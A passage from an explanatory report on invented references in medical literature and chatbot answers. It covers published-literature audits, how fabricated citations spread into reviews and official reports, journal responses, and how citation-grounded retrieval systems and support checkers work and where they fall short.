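To test the argument, researchers could show doctors the same answer with either a real paper or an invented one, and vary how closely the title matches the claim. When the titles match equally well, a doctor who doesn't look the paper up can't tell whether it is real, so real and invented papers should be equally persuasive. Invented references could still be more persuasive on average, because a model can always write a title that matches the claim, even when no real paper does. If that is right, the danger is greatest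 on questions with the least evidence, which are also the ones doctors are most likely to want help with. The experiment could also show whether a very close match makes some specialists suspicious.

### When readers do check

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. When the citation they checked was irrelevant, they trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citation (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). So a citation seems to stop increasing trust once someone checks it and finds it irrelevant.

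It isn't clear that checking caused the loss of trust. People who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it, as predicted by the theory that trust means not monitoring. One bad citation also did no lasting damage to trust, since participants who had looked at an irrelevant web address rated the next few answers about as highly as before. But they had seen only the address. A doctor who searches for a trial and finds that it doesn't exist has a much better reason to distrust the chatbot.

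References can also encourage people to look more closely. Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on answers that included references. However, participants with more trust in the AI answers spent less time on them, so the readers most convinced by a reference may examine it least.

Invented references are easier to expose than subtle clinical errors, as explained earlier, but this makes them less dangerous only if someone looks them up. Suppose that each reader has a 1% chance of looking up a given reference, borrowing Pew's figure purely for illustration. If 100 people independently read a document that contains an invented reference, the chance that at least one looks it up is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so the chance is 1%. Reviewers and editors have let invented references through even in published papers.

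A clinical error may be harder to look up than an invented reference but easier to catch in practice. A doctor who knows to avoid tetracyclines in late pregnancy will notice the wrong drug without looking anything up. If half of all doctors know this, half will catch the error, while only one in 100 will discover that a cited trial does not exist.

An invented reference can also make a factual error harder to catch. The doctor who remembers the rule against tetracyclines in pregnancy may read that a 2019 trial found them safe. Medical advice does change, and she may not have kept up with research on Lyme disease. If she trusts the invented trial more than her memory, she will miss a wrong drug that she would otherwise have caught.

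## Invented references in published medical literature and official reports

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, whose team ran the 26-model test described earlier, used an AI tool to polish a commentary. He checked the references, but the tool had added a citation to a paper that does not exist. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the citation got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. Topaz then set out to count how many such citations get published.

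His team published its audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers.

### How the Lancet audit worked

The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method most fully. Software fetched the PubMed or Crossref record for each identifier and measured how closely it matched the printed reference. When the two differed, further filters, which relied partly on a language model, removed harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles.

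The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of the four had the title, the reference counted as fabricated. If the title turned up under a different identifier, it counted as a reference error, or a metadata error in this report's terms.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch reports 4,406, which is almost certainly an error, because Columbia Nursing's own release, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), gives 4,046.

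| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

News reports often mention a twelvefold increase, which refers to the last column. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

If the stated precision of 91% holds for the whole set, roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references were not fabricated. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its method on 500 records but had published too few details of it.

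The fabrications the audit missed matter more than its false alarms. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software caught. The audit also skipped 28.5 million references without a suitable identifier, and fabrications are probably more common among these. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, more than half of the fabricated references had no DOI or PMID.

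Of the 2,810 papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references and 246 had more. The worst example the team describes is a 2025 paper on ways to reroute urine after surgery, published in a cancer journal. Of its 30 checked references, 18 did not exist, though all 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

The team also reports a 57% higher rate in review articles than in other papers, 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6. Some accounts describe these figures as counts of fabricated references, but they fit the audit's totals only as counts of affected papers. Overall, 11.4 papers per 10,000 were affected, which lies between the two rates. The audit found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, so if the two rates counted references, nearly every paper would have to be a review.

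This affects how to read the 57%, because a paper with 100 references has more chances to include a bad one than a paper with 40, even if both authors are equally careful. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz lists the length of reviews and their authors' greater use of AI to summarise literature as reasons for the gap. The figures show that a given review is more likely to contain an invented reference, which is what someone relying on reviews needs to know, but they don't show that a given reference in a review is more likely to be invented.

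At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The other 45 or so had received some kind of correction, notice or retraction, so CBS News slightly overstated the problem when it reported that none had.

### A second audit with a much larger estimate

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some of the papers were sampled from PubMed Central. The rest were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

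They searched for each reference by title in two large databases and found matches for 95.1%. They then used a language model to help remove items that weren't academic works and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for the rest in Google Scholar.

Some references had always failed to match, because of garbled text or because no database listed the work. That share was fairly steady until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as ordinary error and count only the rise above it:

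estimated hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from earlier years

As a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references went unmatched before chatbots and 1.3% do now, the estimated share of invented references is 0.3%. The method doesn't identify which references are invented.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated, compared with 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues calculate that papers from 2025 in the four collections contain 146,932 hallucinated references, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central.

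The two audits give very different fabrication rates even for PubMed Central. In late 2025, the Lancet audit found about 1.3 fabricated references per 10,000 checked, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 27 per 10,000, roughly 20 times as many. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, which the Lancet audit skipped. The gap would close if a little over 1% of the skipped references were fabricated, which seems plausible, but nobody has checked.

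The Lancet audit also used a stricter test, counting a reference only if it didn't match its own identifier, remained after filtering and was missing from all four databases. Zhao and colleagues count any rise in unmatched titles, whatever the cause. If papers now cite more web pages or very recent preprints that databases haven't listed yet, part of the 0.27% consists of real references.

However, they accept a title as genuine if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so their method can miss an invented reference that several papers have repeated. They consider their estimate a lower bound. It is probably closer to the true total than the Lancet figure of 4,046, but less certain, because the Lancet figure is based on individual references that someone can look up.

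### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread thinly across many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. They conclude that a few dishonest authors can't explain the increase.

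A later audit by Topaz's team complicates this. The team checked 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing and found 1,135 fabricated references in 619 of them, according to its press release, carried by Business News This Week as *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Just 27 papers contained more than a third of the fabricated references. Apparently, most affected authors let through one or two, while a small group lets through many.

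Papers with unmatched references tended to have less experienced authors. Their senior authors had 27.4% fewer earlier publications in PubMed Central and 73.2% fewer in SSRN than other authors in the same field at the same time. Small teams had higher rates of unmatched references than large ones. A newcomer is less likely to be suspicious of an unfamiliar reference, and a lone author has no colleague who might catch it.

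Invented references mostly credit researchers who are already prominent. Zhao and colleagues matched the authors named in hallucinated references on arXiv to real researchers where they could. These researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. This would be expected if models fill author lists with the names that appear most often in their training data. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, so chatbots may be shifting credit in a way that checks for invented titles would not detect.

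### Whether language models are the cause

Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Topaz's team explains the timing by the 100 to 200 days that papers take to get from submission to publication. That delay accounts for only about six of the 18 months, so researchers must also have taken time to start using chatbots for references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the change came when AI tools began to search the web and compile citations automatically, which happened after people had begun using them to polish prose.

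Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence than timing that chatbots contribute to hallucinated references. They estimated how much AI-assisted writing each arXiv abstract contained. Subfields with more of it had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.441), and so did individual papers. This doesn't prove that chatbots invented the references, since authors in a hurry might both use chatbots and neglect their references, but the pattern is hard to explain if chatbots played no part.

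Some authors have explained how invented references got into their papers. In July 2026, *PNAS*, a leading American journal, retracted a commentary about immune tissue in the ageing brain (李 and 梅, 2026, *谁的锅？*). The authors said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PMIDs into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors may well have started with real papers, which makes this mistake especially easy to make. Converting numbers into references feels like clerical work, but a model that doesn't look the numbers up has to guess which papers they belong to.

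Another possible source is paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts to researchers who need publications. The Lancet audit found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so the two explanations overlap.

People can also copy a false reference from one another. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025), the librarian Aaron Tay reports that papers dated 2019 and 2021 had already cited a nonexistent paper that many people probably took for a chatbot's invention. Google Scholar creates entries from reference lists, even when it has no copy of the work, so an invented title can get its own entry. In the 26-model test, models seldom reproduced fabrications already in print. But Zhao and colleagues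 warn that future models may learn them from the papers they train on, and that both authors and automated tools reuse existing reference lists.

Authors copied references from one another long before chatbots, and paper mills aren't new. Both help to explain why the rate was above zero in 2023, but a tenfold increase in three years must have a cause that grew over the same period, most likely the use of language models. No one knows how many of the 4,046 references language models wrote, and Topaz told 林 that the audit showed the problem exists but did not establish its cause.

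Tay's example also weakens the earlier advice to search for the exact title. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. A reader therefore has to find the paper itself, or at least an abstract on the journal's website, because a search engine entry is no longer enough.

### From an invented reference to a patient

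Suppose a review of Lyme disease cites the invented 2019 trial of antibiotics in pregnancy from the earlier example. A guideline panel accepts the review's summary and cites the review to support a recommendation, which a doctor then follows. Anyone who checks the guideline's reference list finds nothing wrong, because the review is real.

The audits document the first step, an invented reference in a published review. Science and Culture Today's *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (2026) reports that 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical-trial papers were among those affected, but it takes these figures from an academic's summary of a *Nature* article. Some evidence also suggests that invented references spread. Topaz says in the Columbia release that other papers already cite some of the false references from the paper that contained 18, and that some appear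 in systematic reviews, which the release doesn't name.

The spread of invented references from reviews to guidelines is still feared rather than documented. Topaz predicted to CBS News that fake references "will end up in those guidelines". Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that such citations may distort risk estimates and clinical recommendations. None of them names a guideline that changed because of an invented reference, or a patient harmed by one.

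The closest documented parallel involves real papers from paper mills. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* reports that 17 of 299 systematic reviews cited such papers at least three times. A US federal rule of January 2023 cited one of the 17 in adding uterine cancer to the conditions linked to the attack on the World Trade Center. Bad papers can thus get into a review that a government relies on, though the citation doesn't prove that they influenced the decision.

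The parallel with paper-mill articles probably makes invented references look more dangerous than they are. A reviewer can copy the patient numbers and results from a paper-mill article into a table and combine them with those of other studies, but an invented reference has no text to copy from. A reviewer who follows the usual method has to obtain each study before extracting its results, and would then discover that this one doesn't exist.

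An invented trial should rarely get into the pooled figures of a careful review, unless the reviewer uses an AI tool to extract the data and the tool makes up the data too. It can get into the introduction or discussion much more easily, because authors often cite a paper there for a single sentence. Narrative reviews, which summarise a field without a systematic search, have no such safeguard. Guideline panels are fairly well protected when they take numbers from systematic reviews, but not when they take background claims from narrative reviews.

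### Official reports and an invented disease

Governments can also publish invented references without going through a journal. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, published in May 2025, cited some studies that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an example of hallucinated content in government policy. The White House blamed formatting problems, but these would not explain references to nonexistent studies.

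A health workforce plan that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador in 2025 also contained false citations. Deloitte said that AI had helped with a small number of citations and that correcting them did not affect its findings. That may well be true, but it would mean that the plan's recommendations were not based on the sources cited for them.

The evidence about Elsa, an AI assistant the FDA introduced for its staff in 2025, is weaker. Employees told journalists that it had made up studies. Their accounts are a good reason for FDA reviewers to check Elsa's output, but they don't show that an invented study affected any drug decision.

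Researchers invented a disease called "bixonimania" and put bogus papers about it online, and chatbots then described it to users as real. Because these papers exist, a chatbot that cites one has not fabricated a reference, and a title search would not expose the error.

### What journals and repositories have done

Editors disagree about what to do when they find an invented reference in a published paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of major medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract the paper, partly because this would make other authors more careful. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the results rely on the reference. Topaz agrees with Resnik and would prefer a correction when one or two incidental references are invented.

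Resnik's rule is better for patients than automatic retraction, provided that journals issue the corrections, which they had hardly begun to do according to the Lancet audit's figures. The argument for automatic retraction is that an author who cites a nonexistent paper can't have read it, which casts doubt on the rest of her work. But it would also remove sound trials from the record because of a stray reference in the introduction, and guideline panels would lose real evidence.

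According to 李 and 梅, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper in May 2026 by an American high-school student who had used AI to find sources and hadn't checked them. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial after the journal's editors, who wrote it, could not explain how several fake references had got into it.

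It is better to catch these references before publication, but ordinary peer review seldom does. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that a librarian looked up all 14 references in a published article on bowel surgery and found that 12 did not exist.

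Topaz's team did find that fabricated references were about twice as common in preprints on medRxiv, a medical repository, as in peer-reviewed articles (37.2 against 16.4 per 10,000). But if journals remove only about 15% of fabricated references, as the bioRxiv figures suggest, most of that difference must have another cause. For example, preprints with fabricated references may be less likely to reach a journal.

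Several publishers have therefore turned to software. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers to their authors if they contain worrying references, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. PLOS was still exploring its options. According to 李 and 梅, the publisher of the *Science* journals says it already checks references automatically and has found no invented ones in the journals' published papers.

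Existing tools for checking references raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
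| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Invented references are much rarer in ordinary papers than in this test, so a larger share of RefChecker's flags would be false alarms. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 in every 10,000 references in PubMed Central are invented. If a journal received 10,000 references at that rate and RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch 26 of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 good ones. An editor would have to check nearly 200 flags for each invented reference found.

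The test used only three documents, and tools may do better on medical papers, where most references have an identifier. The Lancet audit reached 91% precision partly by using those identifiers. A journal could get much of the same benefit by requiring a DOI or PMID wherever one exists and comparing each reference with the record its identifier points to, leaving fewer for people to check.

arXiv relies on punishment. In 2026 it announced that authors who submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references, could face a one-year ban, as The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports. Its earlier screening was not designed to check references, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent ones got through. Their data end in August 2025, so they can't show whether the threat of a ban has made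 authors more careful. It may deter those who know that chatbots invent references, but it won't help an author who thinks she has only asked for some formatting.

Topaz's team has also asked indexing services to attach warnings to the records of affected papers. These warnings could help guideline writers more than most retractions do, because guideline writers often work from search results and may never see a notice on a journal's website. The warnings would help only if someone first screened the papers already in print, and publishers have so far acted on few of the affected papers that the auditors found. In the team's audit of science and engineering papers, published in October 2026, journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers.

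## How citation-grounded generation works

It is better to stop a model from inventing references than to look for invented ones in a finished paper. In *citation-grounded generation*, the model answers from documents that software has fetched for the question, and each statement links to a document or passage. Whether the references are real depends mostly on what happens after the software fetches the documents.

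### One question, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic suits a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has early Lyme disease. The system first turns the question into searches, such as "Lyme disease pregnancy treatment" and "amoxicillin safety pregnancy". Some databases handle whole questions badly. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) had this problem with Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers, so it used a language model to pick out keywords.

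Next, software fetches passages from a collection, such as PubMed abstracts or the full text of guidelines. It can use a keyword search, which looks for the words in the search and gives more weight to rare ones. It can also use a semantic search, which compares embeddings, long lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A semantic search can find a paper on "borreliosis in expectant mothers" even though that title shares no words with the search.

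Semantic search can also return a document that is only similar to what was needed. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a semantic search for a source on chlorotoxin that returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin. They got the best results by retrieving a long list of documents by keyword and then ranking them by meaning, although keywords alone did almost as well.

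A slower model may then rank the passages again. The first search can cover millions of passages because the software computed their embeddings before anyone asked the question. The ranking model processes the question and a passage together, so it is more likely to detect that a study of Lyme disease excluded pregnant women. The software keeps the best few passages, often five or ten.

The software gives each of these passages a label, say A to E, and adds them to the model's input next to the question. It also keeps a table showing which database record each label stands for. The model puts labels after the statements in its answer, for example "Amoxicillin is a suitable treatment for early Lyme disease in pregnancy (A)." The software then replaces A with the authors, title, journal and PMID from the stored record.

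Finally, a checking model compares each statement with the passage it cites. If the passage doesn't support the statement, the system can rewrite the statement, delete it or look for another source.

### Why the cited works exist

Asai and colleagues write the central steps as

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

where x is the question and D is the collection. R is the search, which returns passages from D, and G is the language model, which produces the answer y and its citations C. Every citation must be one of the passages that R returned, and those all came from D. If D contains only real works, C can't contain an invented one.

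Search alone doesn't guarantee accurate references. A model that receives five real passages and then writes its own reference list still generates that list token by token. It will usually copy correctly, but it may make up a coauthor or add a sixth paper from memory. Topaz and colleagues, who found many invented coauthors in their 26-model test, suggest that the search should supply the full record instead of leaving the model to complete it.

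The software has to reject any label that isn't in its table, because the model may write F even when told to use only labels A to E. Checking a label against the table is much easier than finding out whether a title exists.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the collection. A system that used every entry in Google Scholar, including those drawn only from other papers' reference lists, could reproduce an invented reference exactly. A collection that stores the text of each work is safer, though it may still include bogus papers like those about bixonimania.

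Even under these conditions, only the references are guaranteed to be real, and the sentences citing them can still be false. A model could write "A 2019 trial of 412 women found amoxicillin safe (A)" when A is a real guideline that mentions no such trial. Checking the sentence against the cited passage should catch this. The check would miss the error if A were a review that cites an invented trial, because the passage would mention that trial.

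A real source may also be irrelevant, as most were when Jin and colleagues asked models to cite papers by PMID.

### OpenScholar

Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar to answer questions about scientific literature. Ai2, the research institute that helped develop it, announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had accepted a paper on the system. OpenScholar's collection holds 45 million open-access papers, which the researchers split into 234 million passages of 250 words, each with its paper's title attached.

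For each question, OpenScholar uses semantic search to find the 100 closest passages in this collection. It adds abstracts from keyword searches of Semantic Scholar and up to ten papers from a web search restricted to academic sites. A ranking model then scores everything. The system takes no more than three passages from any one paper and gives some weight to how often other papers cite it. The citation weighting probably filters out some poor work, but it could also lower the ranking of a new trial that nobody has had time to cite.

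The language model receives the top passages (ten for questions that need several papers) and writes a draft with citation markers. It then writes up to three comments on the draft. For example, it might comment that the Lyme answer leaves out women who are allergic to penicillin. In that case, it also writes a new search and uses the results to revise the answer. Finally, the same model checks that the retrieved passages support each scientific claim and inserts missing citations.

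Revision doesn't always improve a draft. When Asai and colleagues used the system to produce training examples, a language model rated the first draft above the final version about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the text or made it repetitive. A model that misread a passage while writing may also misread it during the final check.

The researchers used a large model to run this process on thousands of questions, kept the answers that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for both organisation and accuracy, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those answers. They estimate that the smaller model costs about 0.3 cents per question, compared with 5 cents when GPT-4o writes the answer.

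### AMIE and its guidelines

AMIE is a research system from Google that holds text conversations with patients and plans their care. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes two components, one that talks to the patient and another that uses clinical guidelines to write a treatment plan with citations.

The collection contains 627 guideline documents totalling 10.5 million tokens, about five times what the underlying Gemini model could take in at once. The planning component writes up to five searches about the patient, and the software compares them with the guidelines' titles and abstracts. It then puts whole guidelines, six on average, into the model's input instead of cutting them into passages. A typical guideline is 30 to 50 pages long. Keeping it whole preserves the link between a recommendation and the section that explains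 which patients it covers. The model drafts four plans and merges them into one.

AMIE controls citations while the model is writing. Before each token, the software can rule out any option that would break a fixed format, even if it is highly probable. Palepu and colleagues generate this format from the guidelines retrieved for the patient and use it to limit the values the model can enter, including citations. If the system has retrieved six guidelines, the model can cite any of those six but not the imaginary "2023 HPC guidelines".

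This prevents only one of the four guideline failures described earlier. The model could still credit a real guideline with a recommendation it doesn't contain, or cite an old version if the collection is out of date. Palepu and colleagues say that tracing recommendations back to their documents "remains an open problem", especially with many sources in the input. Citing a 40-page guideline also leaves a doctor with much more to read than citing a 250-word passage.

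### Citation recall and precision

Researchers use two main measures to judge how well citations support an answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

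They treat nearly every statement about the outside world as needing support, even an obvious one. The answer below to the question about Lyme disease is hypothetical, as are the four passages that serve as its sources.

| Statement | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin treats early Lyme disease in pregnancy | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Doctors generally avoid tetracyclines late in pregnancy, and these drugs can discolour the child's teeth | B, C | Yes, by B and C together | 2 of 2 |
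| Ticks spread Lyme disease | D | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Untreated Lyme disease can affect the joints | D | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The patient should take amoxicillin three times a day for five days | A | No, because A says 14 days | 0 of 1 |

Four of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 80%. Five of the six citations contribute, so citation precision is 83%. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is low if either measure is low:

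F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Liu and colleagues had people judge the citations of four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, 51.5% of the generated sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

Precision depends heavily on how a study treats partial support. In the last row, passage A supports part of the statement, "three times a day". Liu and colleagues count partial support only when several citations together support the whole statement and none does so alone, so they would give A no credit. Wang and colleagues count any partial support, which would raise precision to 100%. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), the same GPT-3.5 answers scored 39.5% for precision under a widely used rule and 72.3% under a revised one.

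Neither measure shows whether the answer is right, complete or safe. The mistake about five days could leave an infection undertreated, but it lowers the score no more than an unsupported remark about ticks would. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by simply repeating the top search result and citing it, so they also measure whether an answer is correct and reads well.

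### Searching before or after writing

Both OpenScholar and AMIE search before writing. A system can instead have the model answer from memory and then look for a source for each statement. The references will still be real if the software prints them from database records, but the search will not have influenced the answer.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether citations are better when a model searches before answering or when software adds sources afterwards. On questions that Wikipedia can answer, Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's citation recall was 74% when it searched first and 27% when sources were added afterwards. On biomedical questions, Wang and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4o, with 54% for searching first and 80% for adding sources afterwards.

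The most likely reason is that the systems differed in how thoroughly they searched for sources after writing. Gao and colleagues' software chose one passage for each statement from 100 it had already retrieved for the question. Wang and colleagues ran a new PubMed search for every statement and had a language model choose among the results. Their highest recall, 85%, came from a design in which GPT-4o cites passages as it writes and the software then searches again for each statement.

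However, a wrong answer can have good citations. In a test with a smaller model, Wang and colleagues found that searching first raised the share of correct yes-or-no answers from 71% to 83% but lowered citation recall from 59% to 49%. They point out that a citation can support a statement that doesn't answer the question. For example, if a model wrongly recommends tetracycline to the pregnant woman because "tetracyclines treat Lyme disease", a search for that statement will find real papers that support it, but those papers are about other adults.

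Looking only for support makes this worse, because the software may never look for papers that contradict the claim. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes TREC BioGen, a biomedical evaluation that in 2024 required systems to link each statement to supporting documents. In 2025, it added the task of finding citations that contradict a given claim.

Another design has the model quote the exact words that support each statement. Software can then use text matching to confirm that the words appear in the passage, without relying on a second model's judgement. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context, such as when "no increase in birth defects" comes from a study in rats.

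Developers can also train a model to cite better. OpenScholar's small model learned from selected examples, while *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes a model that learns from scores for its own answers. Without training, a system can write several answers and keep the one with the best score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, which raised average recall from 74% to 85%. Some of that gain was inevitable because the same measure selected and graded the answers, but human judges also found that the citations had improved.

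Training on scores is riskier. If the scoring model accepts any passage that mentions the right drug, training will reward answers that cite such passages, whether or not they support the claim.

### Automatic support checkers

People can judge whether a passage supports a statement, but they are too slow to check every answer a chatbot gives. Most systems therefore use a second model to check whether the passage entails the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the passage is.

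Med-V1, the checker that Jin and colleagues built for medicine, has 3 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on large numbers of citations. They trained it on 1.5 million examples in which other language models had generated claims and voted on whether a PubMed article supported them. It scores each claim from −2 (the article strongly contradicts it) to +2 (the article strongly supports it) and generates an explanation for the score.

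Jin and colleagues tested it on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five datasets, with three possible verdicts: support, contradiction or not enough information. Its average accuracy was about 73%, about the same as GPT-5 and other much larger models. An untrained model of the same size scored 51%.

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test. Two reviewers examined 200 of Med-V1's answers that were marked wrong and decided that about 70% involved a badly written claim or a verdict that was also acceptable. If that held for all its errors, the real error rate would be about 8%. That estimate is probably too low. The reviewers could see the model's reasoning, which may have made its verdicts more persuasive, and they didn't look for verdicts marked correct that should have been marked wrong.

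Experts also disagree about whether citations support a statement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between medical annotators was 0.83 on whether citations fully supported a statement, but only 0.66 on whether a single citation contributed. The best models' agreement with the experts was 0.62 and 0.54, respectively. Two small models trained specifically for medical entailment scored 0.26 or below.

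Suppose 80 of 100 statements are supported, and a checker correctly classifies 75% of the supported statements and 75% of the unsupported ones. If the system deletes everything the checker rejects, it removes 15 of the 20 unsupported statements but also 20 of the 80 supported ones. Of the 65 that remain, 92% are supported, up from 80%, but the deleted statements might include a supported warning about an allergy.

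Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 cited statements from published clinical guidelines, and it classified about 5% of the cited articles as contradicting the statement. They reviewed 100 of these cases and confirmed 32, which meant rejecting about two false alarms for each real error. In one confirmed case, a guideline said that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit.

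Med-V1 could neither confirm nor contradict about 41% of the guideline statements, in many cases probably because it uses only titles and abstracts. A system can reduce this problem by searching the full paper when the abstract is inconclusive. Even then, the checker tests whether the paper supports the claim, not whether the study was sound.

### When the search finds nothing

If the collection contains nothing relevant, the search still returns its closest matches unless the developer sets a minimum score. A model that must write a cited answer from those passages can't invent a paper, so it is likely to cite a real one that doesn't support the claim. Topaz and colleagues think a model should abstain when it can't ground a citation, and a search system needs a way to abstain at several points.

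*AI-Assisted Tools for Scientific Review Writing* describes a system that discards retrieved text with a relevance score below 0.9. If nothing passes, the software can report that it found no suitable source instead of writing an answer. This kind of score measures how closely a passage resembles the search, so a paper on Lyme disease in men could easily pass without helping to answer a question about a pregnant woman.

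The model must also be able to leave a claim without a source. If a fixed format like AMIE's required a citation for every recommendation and allowed only the six retrieved guidelines, the model would have to choose one even when none applied. Adding "no source found" as an allowed value solves this. After the support check, the system can delete a claim or mark it as unsupported instead of attaching the nearest available paper.

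How often a system declines to answer depends partly on how its developers intend people to use it. Of the four search engines that Liu and colleagues tested, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of 1,450 questions and the others less than 0.5%. NeevaAI displayed its answers above ordinary search results, so users still had those results when it declined. The other three were chatbots, which had to reply with something. Declining more questions did not give NeevaAI better citations, so it wasn't simply avoiding the questions it would have answered badly.

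A good refusal also describes what the system searched, because a search of one collection can't establish that no trial exists. A more useful reply to the doctor would be that the system found a guideline recommending amoxicillin in pregnancy but, among the PubMed abstracts it searched, no randomised trial in pregnant women. She could then follow the guideline, knowing what kind of evidence was missing.

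## What grounding fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval can almost eliminate invented references if the software copies each reference from a database record. It does much less to ensure that the cited papers support the claims.

### The same models with and without retrieval

Asai and colleagues looked up the papers that models cited when answering biomedical research questions. OpenScholar-8B is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the first and last rows of the table nearly compare the same model with and without retrieval. Citation F1, defined earlier, runs from 0 to 100 here.

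| System | Papers cited per answer | Invented | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 5.58 | 97.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 5.24 | 94.8% | 0.2 |
| OpenScholar-8B, with retrieval | 6.25 | 0.0% | 50.8 |

GPT-4o's rate is far above the 35.9% that Topaz and colleagues found for the same model, probably mainly because the questions cover narrow subjects such as bioimaging and each needs several papers. University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) gives the rate as 78% to 90%, lower than the paper's own count for biomedicine.

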